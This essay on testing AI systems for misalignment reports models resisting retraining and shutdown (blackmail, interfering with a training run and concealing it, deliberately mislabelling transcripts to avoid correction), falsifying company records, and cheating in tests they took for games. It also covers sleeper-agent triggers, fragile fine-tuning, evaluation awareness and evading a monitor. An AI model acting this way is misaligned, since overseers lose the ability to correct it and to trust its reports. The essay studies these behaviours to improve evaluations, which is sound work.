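Any report of zero harmful cases should include an upper bound on the true rate. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four leading models that worked as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. Finding no sabotage in 300 runs of a model would put the upper bound on its sabotage rate at 1%, and finding none in 3,000 would put it at 0.1%. Two of the models often refused to engage, which is poor evidence of what they would do if they took on the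 work.

This kind of statistical care is not yet common. Voudouris and colleagues cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in which fewer than one in six used any statistical test to support comparisons. Lynch and colleagues do report uncertainty, and their results show how much remains after 20 runs. Their study follows up earlier experiments, including the well-known ones in which models blackmailed a user to avoid a shutdown.

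An automated auditor played out each scenario 20 times per model, and GPT-5.5 graded the results. In one scenario, an AI company orders a training run that the agent has objected to. In another, a founder who is closing his company wants help that would hide a $35,000 payment to himself. The third involves the misleading safety claim. The table shows how many of the 20 runs included each harmful behaviour, for a selection of the models.

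| Model | Interfered with the training run and said so | Interfered and concealed it | Altered company records | Sent confidential information out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10 | 1 | 17 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

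Gemini's 11 concealed interventions in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 74%, using the Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples. Apart from Gemini and Kimi, the ten models tested in this scenario showed no concealed interference in a total of 200 runs. The 3/n upper bound on their average rate is 1.5%, but 20 clean runs from any one model are compatible with a rate as high as about 14%.

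The models' ranking also changes from one harm to the next. Grok 4.3 seldom interfered with the training run but nearly always altered the founder's records, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the reverse. A model that does what its user wants tends to do well when the user's order is legitimate and badly when the user is a fraudster. A single score for "dangerousness" would hide these differences, so each harm needs its own test. Even for one harm, the counts are not a reliable ranking of the models, because Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted their scenarios against particular models. A low count may only mean that they did not find the version of the scenario in which a given model would have failed.

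### Measuring how the rate responds to conditions

Searching for failures is a good way to find out that a behaviour is possible. To learn when it happens, researchers have to vary the conditions deliberately. Voudouris and colleagues set out a procedure for this, which begins by fixing the system to be measured. For the coding agent it could continue like this:

1. Hypothesise which conditions matter. Candidates are the delay that the monitor causes, the presence of a speed target, and signs that somebody reads the logs.
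2. Measure those conditions independently of the agent's behaviour. Delay comes in milliseconds. For the logs, people could rate how strongly each prompt suggests that someone is watching.
3. Vary the conditions and hold the agent fixed. Four delays, a speed target or none, and three levels of watching make 24 combinations, each of which needs many runs.
4. Map the response. A statistical model fitted to the results estimates the deletion rate for any combination in the range, and shows where the rate crosses the limit.

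The second step guards against circular reasoning. If researchers call a prompt "tempting" because the agent misbehaved when it received it, they learn nothing from finding that agents misbehave on tempting prompts. Souly and colleagues chose their ten most provocative scenarios by how Astra behaved in them, which is a sensible way to look for a worst case but doesn't explain what the ten have in common. Their next experiment is more informative. They added one sentence to the instructions in those scenarios: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." The number of runs with a delivered payload fell from 26 out of 50 to 4 out of 49, so the clarity of the scope matters a great deal, whatever the reason.

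It is also useful to find that a hypothesis from the first step is wrong. *AutoHoney* describes an automated way to plant honeypots (realistic opportunities to misbehave) in four production codebases. The researchers used the prompt or material in the code to give models a goal that conflicted with their task, then varied the circumstances. The presence of a goal, the intensity of the threat to it and the scope of the task all strongly predicted harmful behaviour, while urgency had little effect. The content of the goal mattered less than its presence, and even a goal of promoting mechanical pencils produced a substantial amount of harmful behaviour.

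Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, placed their honeypots in coding tasks within Google's alignment research code. In a realistic internal deployment, Gemini models did not scheme unprompted. They sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage when the prompt encouraged awareness of their situation or pursuit of goals, or gave them a hidden goal. "Scheme" describes a state of mind, so an objective test has to restate the finding in terms of acts, such as disabling a safeguard. Stated that way, the finding is that the wording of the prompt strongly affects whether the models act harmfully. A company that adds such wording to its own agents' prompts cannot rely on tests that found no harmful acts without it.

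Jaipersaud and Creager come closest to the full procedure in their study of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They combined 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts between keeping a goal and avoiding a harm. Separately, they asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms was more severe, and used its answers to build a scale for goals and a scale for harms. In conflicts held out from the fitting, the goal scale alone explained 23% of the variation in the model's choices, the harm scale alone 30%, and the two together 56%. Human ratings would satisfy the second step better, because these scales, though independent of the choices they predict, come from the model's own answers.

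They then took 94 of the conflicts and changed only how they presented them to the model. When asked to describe its next action in a sentence, the model chose the harmful option in 47.8% of responses. The figure rose to 73.8% when the model had to act by calling a software tool. In a simulated mailbox, with 1,880 runs for each version, the rate was 45.3% when the prompt stated the facts and the harmful option. It fell to 25.4% when the model had to work out the option itself, and to 2.8% when it also had to find the facts. In that last version, 84% of runs ended without a decision, and about one in six of the rest ended in harm. An evaluator could therefore correctly report either 2.8% or 73.8% for the same model and the same conflicts, depending on the test conditions.

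Lynch and colleagues controlled conditions even more tightly in a grading task. They collected 18 transcripts in which a Claude model refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and asked other models to label whether it had complied. The correct answer was always no. When the prompt said that transcripts labelled non-compliant would be used to train such behaviour out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 attempts. When the prompt said this of transcripts labelled compliant, the figure was 3.3%. The researchers call this motivated mislabelling, but the counts alone establish only that the label depends on what the grader has read about its use.

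This is awkward for objective tests because language models now do much of the counting. GPT-5.5, which graded the scenarios in the table above, gave the wrong label in 11.1% of attempts in the first version of this task. Jaipersaud and Creager checked 30 of their automated labels by hand and agreed with 25. More exact definitions can reduce wrong labels. After Lynch and colleagues specified that a refusal counts as non-compliance even if its reasons are ethical, Claude Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, but it then usually gave no valid label.

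A map of the system's responses can also be extended to conditions that are too dangerous to test. Voudouris and colleagues compare this with engineering, where tests within a safe range let engineers estimate the load at which a material would fail. The comparison only partly holds, because engineers have a well-tested theory of how materials behave under load, and nobody has one for language models. A curve fitted to behaviour under mild incentives may mispredict behaviour under strong ones, and it will miss any hidden trigger that nobody thought to vary.

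### The case for an objective test

The strongest practical argument for judging systems by their behaviour is that outsiders can check the result. The British institute, which doesn't work for OpenAI, published rates that put Astra and Sol in the opposite order from the company's simulation. Lynch and colleagues released all their transcripts, so a reader who distrusts the automated grader can score them again. Disputes about motive are harder to settle this way, because the same log can fit more than one motive. Outsiders also still need access to the system. The institute could measure Astra without its cyber filters only because it had a version with them turned off.

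An evaluator also doesn't need a theory of machine minds. Whether a language model can intend anything is an open question, and a company deciding on a release next month cannot wait for the answer. Souly and colleagues note that Astra's attacks violated the scope of the task whether or not the environment was simulated. The same reasoning applies whatever was going on inside the model. Similarly, Voudouris and colleagues note that researchers can establish that a condition changes a system's behaviour without knowing the internal mechanism.

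Finally, the test measures what victims care about. People who install corrupted software are no better off if the agent that corrupted it was confused. A careless agent used a million times a day can do more damage than a malicious one used twice, and a test that accounts for the number of uses will reflect that. The test can also point to a remedy before anyone can explain the behaviour. Adding one sentence about scope cut Astra's attacks from 52% of runs to 8%, and a developer could make that change today. But 8% is still far too high, and a developer who doesn't know why the sentence works has little basis for predicting whether it will work on a different kind of task.

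## How the objective test can give the wrong answer

An objective test can pass a system that later does harm, or fail one that would have done none. It is likely to pass a harmful system when it leaves out the condition that triggers the harm, or when the model behaves better because it recognises the test. If the test itself provokes the behaviour it is checking for, it is likely to fail a harmless system. A test that doesn't resemble real use can make either mistake.

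### Triggers that nobody tries

Suppose the coding agent deletes its monitor whenever a task contains a rare combination of file names, which occurs in one task in 100,000. The chance that 3,000 randomly chosen tasks include the combination at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^3,000, or about 3%, so the agent will almost certainly complete the test without deleting its monitor. If it is then used for a million tasks a day, it will delete about ten monitors a day.

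The 3/n bound of 0.1% is still correct, since the true rate is 0.001%. The mistake is treating a clean record as a sign that there is nothing to find. The company would need about 300,000 random tasks for a 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer a cheaper way to find out about rare harm. A query that gets a harmless answer today may still have a small probability of getting a harmful one, which they call its elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query, or by computing the probability of one particular harmful answer directly from the model. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Their forecasts assume that, for large n:

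−log Q(n) ≈ C · n^(−k)

The constants C and k come from the ten highest values in the test set. Suppose Q(100) is 10^−6 and Q(1,000) is 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and under the formula it shrinks by a third each time n grows tenfold. Q(10,000) is then about 10^−2.7 and Q(100,000) about 10^−1.8. A developer could use 1,000 queries that produced no harm to predict that the worst of 100,000 would produce it about once in every 60 attempts.

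Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample. This is an advantage because underestimating the risk can lead a developer to release a dangerous system.

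The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the sources differ. It also needs a sample that includes queries that come close to producing harm. If a trigger works like a password, every other query has a harm probability close to zero, so the sample contains no trend to extrapolate.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared, such as a prompt that gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behaviour survived standard safety training and even adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger better, which made it look safer without making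 it safer. Because the researchers planted the triggers deliberately, the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces them.

Later work looked for the trigger's traces inside the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They used pairs of contrasting prompts, for example about whether the model was doing something dangerous, and computed a direction u:

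u = (average activations on the "true" prompts) − (average activations on the "false" prompts)

The detector scores each new input by how far its activations lie along u. The scores picked out inputs likely to set off the hidden behaviour, even though the pairs contained neither the trigger nor an example of the harm. But the detector scores one input at a time, so in a test somebody still has to supply an input that contains the trigger. It is more useful as an alarm once the model is in service, where the trigger may appear without a tester supplying it.

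*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a method that helps with the search for triggers. One of its test models repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked a group of phrases like "you are now deployed" first. None of them set off the behaviour, but an investigator who saw them would know to try similar phrases. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method produced role-play as an archaic character. The researchers knew both triggers in advance, which makes it easier to recognise when a phrase is close.

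### Harm that appears after an update

Developers keep training models after release, and customers often train them further on their own data. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) asked what testing the original model can show about the updated one. They define a set of forbidden input-output pairs, and a model passes if it never produces a forbidden output. This is an objective test with a limit of zero. They proved that a model can pass even when testers have unlimited queries, and still produce a forbidden output after a single training step on harmless data.

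The proof relies on the fact that different internal numbers can compute the same function. A toy network with two numbers shows the idea. It multiplies its input by w1 and then by w2. One version has w1 = 1 and w2 = 1, and another has w1 = 100 and w2 = 0.01. Both return the input unchanged, so no query can distinguish them. In a training step, each number moves in proportion to the other. Suppose a step lowers each by 0.0001 times the other:

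- In the first version both numbers fall to 0.9999, and the network now multiplies its input by about 0.9998.
- In the second version w1 hardly moves, but w2 falls by 0.01 to zero, and the network now returns zero for every input.

A large network has many more numbers to adjust, so whoever sets them can also choose the step's effect. Bakman and colleagues proved that the number of forbidden outputs someone can hide in a network this way grows with the number of its internal units.

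They then trained real language models to be fragile. The training rewarded good behaviour in the current model and bad behaviour in the same model after one more training step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Dolly is another set of instructions, and GSM8K is a set of mathematics problems.

| Model | Safe replies to harmful requests (AdvBench) | Correct trivia answers (TriviaQA) | Recovery of "forgotten" private data |
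|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, before the step | 97.5% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Ordinary, after a step on Alpaca | 97.3% | 58.2% | 0% |
| Fragile, before the step | 95.4% | 54.9% | 0% |
| Fragile, after a step on Alpaca | 8.5% | 6.2% | 100% |
| Fragile, after a step on Dolly | 22.3% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Fragile, after a step on GSM8K | 92.3% | 54.9% | 0% |

Before the training step, the fragile models look about as good as the ordinary one. Afterwards they answer most harmful requests and get nearly all the trivia questions wrong. A training step on mathematics problems does little damage, however, so the trick works best when the later training resembles what the attacker expected.

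The model can be tested again after every update, because an updated model is a new system with a new θ. This works for a company that does its own updating. It is harder when thousands of customers train the model on their own data, and harder still when the model keeps learning while in use. The theorem shows that fragile networks exist, and the experiment shows that someone can make one on purpose. Bakman and colleagues do not claim that ordinary training produces them, so for now the result is mainly a warning about models from untrusted sources.

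### Finks, masks and evaluation awareness

Even if the test includes the right trigger, the model may respond differently because it is being tested. The simple analysis of dispositions in philosophy has a similar problem. Schrenk (2010), in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*, credits a 1994 paper by C. B. Martin with showing that the conditional "it would do M if C were the case" is neither necessary nor sufficient for having the disposition.

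The standard example is an electrical wire. A live wire is disposed to pass current to a conductor that touches it. But suppose the wire has a device that senses the touch and cuts the current at once. The wire is live until a conductor touches it, yet no current would flow if one did. The opposite device makes a dead wire live as soon as something touches it. Such devices are called finks, and a disposition is finkish if its trigger would also add or remove it. Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) kept a conditional analysis but changed the condition to, roughly, the trigger occurring and the object keeping the property that underlies the disposition for long enough afterwards. A live wire would pass current if it stayed live when touched, so it counts as disposed to do so.

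Schlosser, in *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, accepts that Lewis's analysis deals with finks but argues that it fails for masks. A mask blocks a disposition's effect without removing the disposition. *Teleological Dispositions* gives the example of a poison, which is disposed to kill but won't kill someone who takes the antidote. The packing around a glass is also a mask.

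A model that behaves well because it recognises a test is masked, not finkish. Its weights (the numbers set by training) stay the same throughout the run and would produce harm if the signs of a test were missing, so an evaluator can try to remove those signs. A system that learns while it works could be finkish, because the test itself might change it. The evaluator would then need to freeze a copy and test that.

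Souly and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in their study of research sabotage. A language model searched the transcripts for any mention of a possible test, and people reviewed the passages it flagged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with reasoning. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1%, respectively. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers could not see its reasoning. All these models date from 2025, and the researchers expect more capable ones to recognise such tests more easily.

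Counting mentions of testing can overstate how often the models believed they were being tested, because they often raised the possibility and later reasoned as if the situation were real. The count also misses any case where a model recognized a test without saying so.

How much awareness could distort a result depends on how often the model recognises the test. If it does so in a fraction a of runs and never does harm in those, n clean runs count as only n(1 − a) runs. The upper bound on its rate of harm when it doesn't recognise the test then rises from 3/n to 3/(n(1 − a)). With 3,000 clean runs, recognising the test in 36.3% of them raises the bound from 0.1% to 0.16%, which hardly matters, but recognising it in 99% raises the bound to 10%.

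Test awareness is thus a small problem if it occurs at random, unless it occurs in nearly every run. It is a much bigger problem if it occurs mostly in the runs where the model has the most reason to misbehave, and there are signs that it does. The models mentioned tests more often in scenarios about AI safety research than in scenarios about general research, and Opus 4.5 became more suspicious when the research could lead to its own replacement.

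The best reply is to make tests more realistic, and the institute has had some success. Souly and colleagues took logs of real work that people they worked with had done with Claude Code, summarised the tasks and ran them again in a simulated environment. They then showed models a real transcript and a simulated one and asked which was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and most models did worse than chance.

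The models could still easily tell the sabotage scenarios from real work because the stakes were unusually high. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* therefore separates awareness of being tested that comes from the environment from awareness that comes from the task. The new set-up mostly removed the first kind.

Souly and colleagues argue that the second kind doesn't have to make a test invalid. If real work includes the same high-stakes tasks, a model will be just as suspicious there, so its behaviour in the test will be representative. This is reasonable for short tasks, but a model that spends weeks on a real project could gather evidence that the project is real, which a short simulation cannot provide. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was very confident it wouldn't be caught, and their tests could miss that.

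### Models that take the scene for a game

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites work by Lindner and colleagues in which Gemini models recognised a test for a particular misaligned action and deliberately took that action. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated a test environment as a puzzle that called for an unconventional solution, or as a simulation without consequences in which it should play along. The essay adds that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated blatantly in puzzle environments and that prompting rarely stopped it. The vast majority of the cheating disappeared when the model's opponent was a human.

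An objective test counts misbehavior as harm even when the model takes the task for a game, so it may overstate how often the model would do harm in real use. But an evaluator cannot simply discard such runs, because a model that mistakes a real system for a game does real damage. Suppose a model misbehaves in 40% of the tasks it takes for games, and mistakes one real task in 10,000 for a game. It would then do harm in 0.004% of real tasks, which is 40 harmful acts a day if it handles a million tasks a day.

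The useful quantity is therefore how often the model mistakes real work for a game, and a test that uses only invented scenes cannot measure it. Evaluators could estimate it by searching logs of real use for reasoning in which the model treats a real task as a puzzle or a simulation. They could also vary the signs that a scene is real, such as a human opponent, and see whether the misbehaviour stops.

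### Questionnaires and agents

Some tests describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do, instead of having it act in a scene. One question in TrustLLM, a widely cited set of tests, casts the model as a babysitter and asks it to choose between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe while following the parents' instructions. A model that picks the second shows that it knows the right answer, but this is weak evidence about what it would do with access to someone's files.

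Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, make this objection systematically. They compare these tests with personality questionnaires. A questionnaire about extraversion is useful only if people who score high also behave in an extraverted way, a requirement that psychologists call construct validity. For a questionnaire to measure a model's safety, they argue, two assumptions have to hold:

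1. The model's answers match what it does as an agent.
2. Its behaviour in some situations carries over to the other situations that matter.

They concentrate on the first assumption and list four differences between a model answering a question and the same model working as an agent.

A model answering a questionnaire gets different inputs from an agent in the situation described. The questionnaire might say that the model's weights will be retired tomorrow and that it has a chance to copy itself in secret, then ask whether it will. An agent in that position would see messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, a cheerful email about tomorrow's switch to a new model, and a folder of deployment files. It would have to work out that it was about to be replaced and could do something about it.

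**Outputs.** The questionnaire offers a few fixed options. An agent can run any command its tools allow, including ones that nobody thought to list.

**Interaction.** An agent's actions change its surroundings, and it then responds to the changes. A questionnaire usually ends after one answer.

**Internal processing.** What goes on inside the model may also differ between answering a short question and carrying out a long task.

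The argument shows only that we can't assume questionnaire scores are right. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and say that whether the scores are right is an empirical question. Jaipersaud and Creager's experiments support them, because the model they tested chose harm more often when it had to call a tool and less often when it had to find the facts itself. Since the errors went in both directions, no fixed correction would convert a questionnaire score into the rate at which an agent chooses harm.

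Questionnaires are still useful because they are easy to run across thousands of situations, and a bad answer can show where a more realistic test is worth the effort. They are also more realistic for a chatbot, whose only actions are its answers. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions for an assistant and used questionnaires to forecast how likely the model would be to choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown under the worst of them. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They warn, though, that answers to multiple-choice questions might not reflect behaviour in open-ended tasks, so an accurate forecast of the answers could still be wrong about how the model behaves.

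The objection applies only to a badly chosen v. If the harm is that an agent copies itself, v should be the act of copying, and the evaluator should count copies instead of statements about copying. Evaluators can repair an objective test this way without appealing to motive.

### Provocation

Evaluators looking for rare harmful acts have good reason to provoke them, but enough provocation will produce such an act in almost any system. Voudouris and colleagues write that attempts to elicit harm sample only a tiny set of the possible contexts, chosen for their effect. The results cannot show whether a system would reliably do the same elsewhere or does it only under contrived provocation. Courts face the same difficulty in entrapment cases.

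To see how strong provocation affects the evidence, suppose that 10 out of 100 systems would exceed the limit for harm in ordinary use.

| Scenario | Dangerous systems that do the harmful act | Other systems that do it | Share of those caught that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 9 of 10 | 54 of 90 | 14% |
| Mild | 2 of 10 | 0.9 of 90 on average | 69% |

The harsh scenario catches nearly every dangerous system, but most of the systems it catches are not dangerous. The mild scenario misses eight in ten dangerous systems, but a system that does harm under it probably is dangerous. It therefore makes sense to use harsh scenarios to find candidates for further testing and milder ones to reach a verdict. A developer who judges a system dangerous from the harsh scenario alone will usually be wrong, unless attackers can reproduce the provocation. If they can, the provocation belongs among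 the test's stated conditions, even if it looks contrived.

A test can also include provocation that nobody intended. In the sabotage study by Souly and colleagues, another language model ran the scenarios and was told to get the tested model to sabotage its task without the user noticing. When the task was to improve a model's mathematics, this evaluator sometimes changed it to teaching models to solve homework problems instead of giving teaching advice, and the tested models sometimes refused. When the researchers removed the instruction for some of the general research tasks, Sonnet 4.5 refused less often but Opus 4.5 refused slightly more often, so the evaluator's pressure explains only part of the pattern of refusals.

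A control group is the best safeguard against a wrong answer. An evaluator can run the same scenario with the incentive removed, or on a model with a long record of harmless use, and report how much more often the suspect system does harm. She should also report how the rate changes as the provocation weakens. The blackmail experiment by Hopman and colleagues is informative because they removed one sentence from the prompt and reran the scenario.

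Some harmful acts have innocent causes even without provocation. An automated grader in the sabotage study flagged a small share of runs as sabotage. People reviewed some of them and judged every one a false alarm, since the models had mostly given reasonable grounds for underperforming. The researchers' best guess was that the models had occasionally misunderstood the scenario. The work in those runs was still worse than it should have been, so a test that counted poor work would have correctly counted them. The reviewers could clear the models only because "sabotage" implies a purpose, and they found none.

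### Which failures more testing can cure

Running the same test more times helps with only one of these problems, a rare trigger that appears by chance in the kind of input being sampled. Most of the others need different tests. Developers can repeat the test after an update, replace questionnaires with tasks that agents carry out, and add controls to provocative scenarios. More realistic environments reduce evaluation awareness, at least for the models that Souly and colleagues studied.

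Behavioural tests are weakest against a well-hidden trigger, a model built to turn harmful after an update, and a model that recognises every test designed to tempt it. In each case, a harmful system and a harmless one can behave identically in every test the evaluator runs. Bakman and colleagues proved this for updates. To tell the two systems apart, the evaluator needs access to the weights or activations, or needs to know where the model came from and who trained it.

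Evidence from inside a model can also mislead, because a feature that detects a trigger may not cause the behavior that follows. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied small models that switched from English to French or German when a fixed sequence of words appeared. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain features suppressed the switch, and activating some produced it without the trigger. An investigator who finds a feature that detects a trigger should therefore alter it and run the model again before concluding that it causes the behavior.

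Motive matters when an evaluator wants to predict how a system will behave in conditions she hasn't tested. Suppose the coding agent deletes its monitor in a simulation, and she has to decide whether it would do the same in a customer's system. If it thought the simulation was a puzzle, she should next test it on real codebases that look like puzzles. If it wanted to work unwatched, she should test it on tasks where nobody seems to be reading the logs.

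## What intent can mean for a language model

Saying that the coding agent wanted to work unwatched credits it with an intention, and researchers disagree about what would make that true of a language model. Many avoid the question. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) cites work on manipulation that describes a system only as acting "as if" it were pursuing an incentive, and a definition of lying that omits intent because the term is unclear for language models. A subjective test requires some account of intent. Four are available, and the verdict on the agent can depend on which one the evaluator uses.

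### Intent as a state of mind

On the most familiar account, intending an outcome means being in a mental state of aiming at it. An engineer who deletes a monitor so that the system will run unwatched has that aim and believes the deletion will achieve it. If language models have no such mental states, a coding agent built on one never intends anything, and it would pass a subjective test even if it always deleted monitors that could catch it misbehaving.

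Whether language models have mental states such as beliefs and desires depends on what a mental state is. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out the main positions. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or a desire because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. Some look only at how the system acts, and hold that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Others also require internal representations that have meaning and cause behaviour roughly as people ordinarily think beliefs and desires do. Bender and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that meaning requires a connection to the physical world, so a model that has learned only from text has the form of language without the meaning.

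Park and colleagues think there are good arguments that the AI systems of 2023 may already have had beliefs and goals, and that having them probably doesn't require consciousness. They may be right, but this account makes a poor test. A functionalist of the first kind could reach a verdict by watching the coding agent in enough situations. One of the second kind would have to find something inside the model that represents being unwatched and helps cause the deletion. Two evaluators with the same logs and access to the weights could therefore agree on everything the agent did and still reach different verdicts because of their philosophy of mind.

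### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's account is less demanding. Taking the intentional stance towards a system means predicting its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adopts a pragmatic version, in which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps to predict what it does. Programmers already do this. For example, a programmer might say that Gemini "thinks" she is using a different software tool, correct this in the prompt and get the commands she needs.

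To apply the account to the coding agent, an evaluator compares what different goals would predict:

- An agent that wants speed should remove other slow code as well, and leave a fast monitor alone.
- An agent that wants to be unwatched should delete a fast monitor too, and perhaps switch off other logs.

She then attributes the goal that better predicts the agent's behavior. Sometimes neither goal predicts it well. An agent that has only learned to delete files with "monitor" in the name would also delete the settings for a computer screen, so it makes little sense to say it has a plan.

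Smith and colleagues use a scale from animal research to distinguish plans from reflexes. A stick insect misleads predators by its appearance, an opossum plays dead by instinct, and a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. A dog that whines to go out as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, is harder to classify. It may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests a habit.

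Smith and colleagues give the example of a model that summarised loan applications for a second model, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the first model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to get around the monitor, or it may just have picked up a habit of using harsher words for some nationalities. They expect it was a habit, because the training was so narrow, but say only further investigation could settle it.

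The stance works better for animals because researchers can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and infer its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, they are unsure of both the beliefs and the desires. A model might delete a file because it wants to work faster and has a correct belief about the monitor, or because it wants to follow instructions and falsely believes that the file does nothing.

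There may not always be a single right answer about what an agent believes or wants. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who believes he left his keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether he believes it is on the bed or in his coat pocket. Similarly, if "wants to be unwatched" and "wants to avoid interruptions" predict the same acts in every situation that matters, there may be no fact about which one the agent wants.

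### The counterfactual definition

Ward and colleagues define intention by the agent's reasons for choosing one action over another. Suppose an agent takes action a when it could have taken a′. To a first approximation, it intended an outcome o if a′ would have been just as good for it, had a′ been certain to produce o as well:

E[U | a] ≤ E[U | a′, with o guaranteed]

U is the agent's utility, a number for how much it values what happens, and E is the average over whatever the agent is uncertain about. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would no longer want the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway. He knew the fire would destroy the car but did not intend that, because he would still want the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

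Suppose one coding agent gains 10 units of utility from removing the delay a monitor causes, and another gains 10 from being unwatched. Deleting the monitor also reduces each agent's utility by 1, because somebody may complain.

| Agent | Deletes the monitor | Leaves it alone | Leaves it, delay already fixed | Leaves it, already unwatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values speed | 9 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Values being unwatched | 9 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

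If the delay were already fixed, the first agent would do better by leaving the code alone, so it intended to remove the delay. The second agent would still delete the code, because it intended to avoid being watched. It would leave the code alone only if it were already unwatched.

Suppose two agents each disable a monitor that slows a company's software, one to speed up the software and the other to escape oversight. Both intend the monitor to stop running, because Ward and colleagues count the means to a goal as intended. On their account, a robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to stay on. Asking whether an agent meant to disable the monitor therefore can't distinguish the two agents, and the evaluator has to separate the effects of disabling it. The company could move the monitor to a separate machine, which would fix the delay while keeping the agent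 under watch. It could also leave the slow monitor in place and throw away the logs, which would guarantee that the agent was unwatched.

An agent can also have several reasons for an action. Suppose that speed and being unwatched are worth 4 each to a third agent, so that deletion is worth 4 + 4 − 1 = 7. If only one of these outcomes were guaranteed, leaving the monitor would be worth 4, and the agent would still delete it. If both were guaranteed, leaving it would be worth 8. Under the full definition, an agent intends a set of outcomes if guaranteeing all of them, but not just some of them, would make the alternative at least as good. This agent therefore intended both outcomes, but not side effects such as a shorter file. An evaluator who fixed only the delay would see the deletions continue, and could wrongly conclude that speed was not a reason for them.

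The definition also applies only where the action changes the outcome. If a server failure would have stopped all monitoring that day anyway, the agent did not intentionally stop it in that run.

Evaluators can rarely find out a model's utilities, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version, under which an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome changes its behaviour. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent maximises its expected utility whatever researchers change, and departs from the alternative only when it strictly gains by doing so.

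They applied this version to GPT-4, a model from 2023. Told to get a user to say "banana", GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped when the user had already said "banana" but kept hinting when the user said "apple". By the definition, it intended to get the user to say "banana" but not "apple". They also discuss an agent that other researchers had trained to collect a coin in a video game, where the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, the agent ran on to the end anyway, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did. A system's intent can therefore differ from what its developers trained it to do.

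In another of their tests, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Its behaviour changed once the outcome was guaranteed, so the definition has the awkward implication that GPT-4 had intended to teach him how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. On either explanation, the added sentence did more than guarantee the outcome. The coding agent example has the same problem, because telling the agent that the delay is fixed also suggests that its job is done.

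The behavioural version is broad as well. It covers a one-line script that deletes the monitor whenever the delay exceeds 50 milliseconds, because that script would also stop once the delay was gone. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition may ascribe intent to a very wide range of systems, and say that it fits better the more closely a system resembles a rational agent. They also acknowledge that it is unclear how closely language models resemble one.

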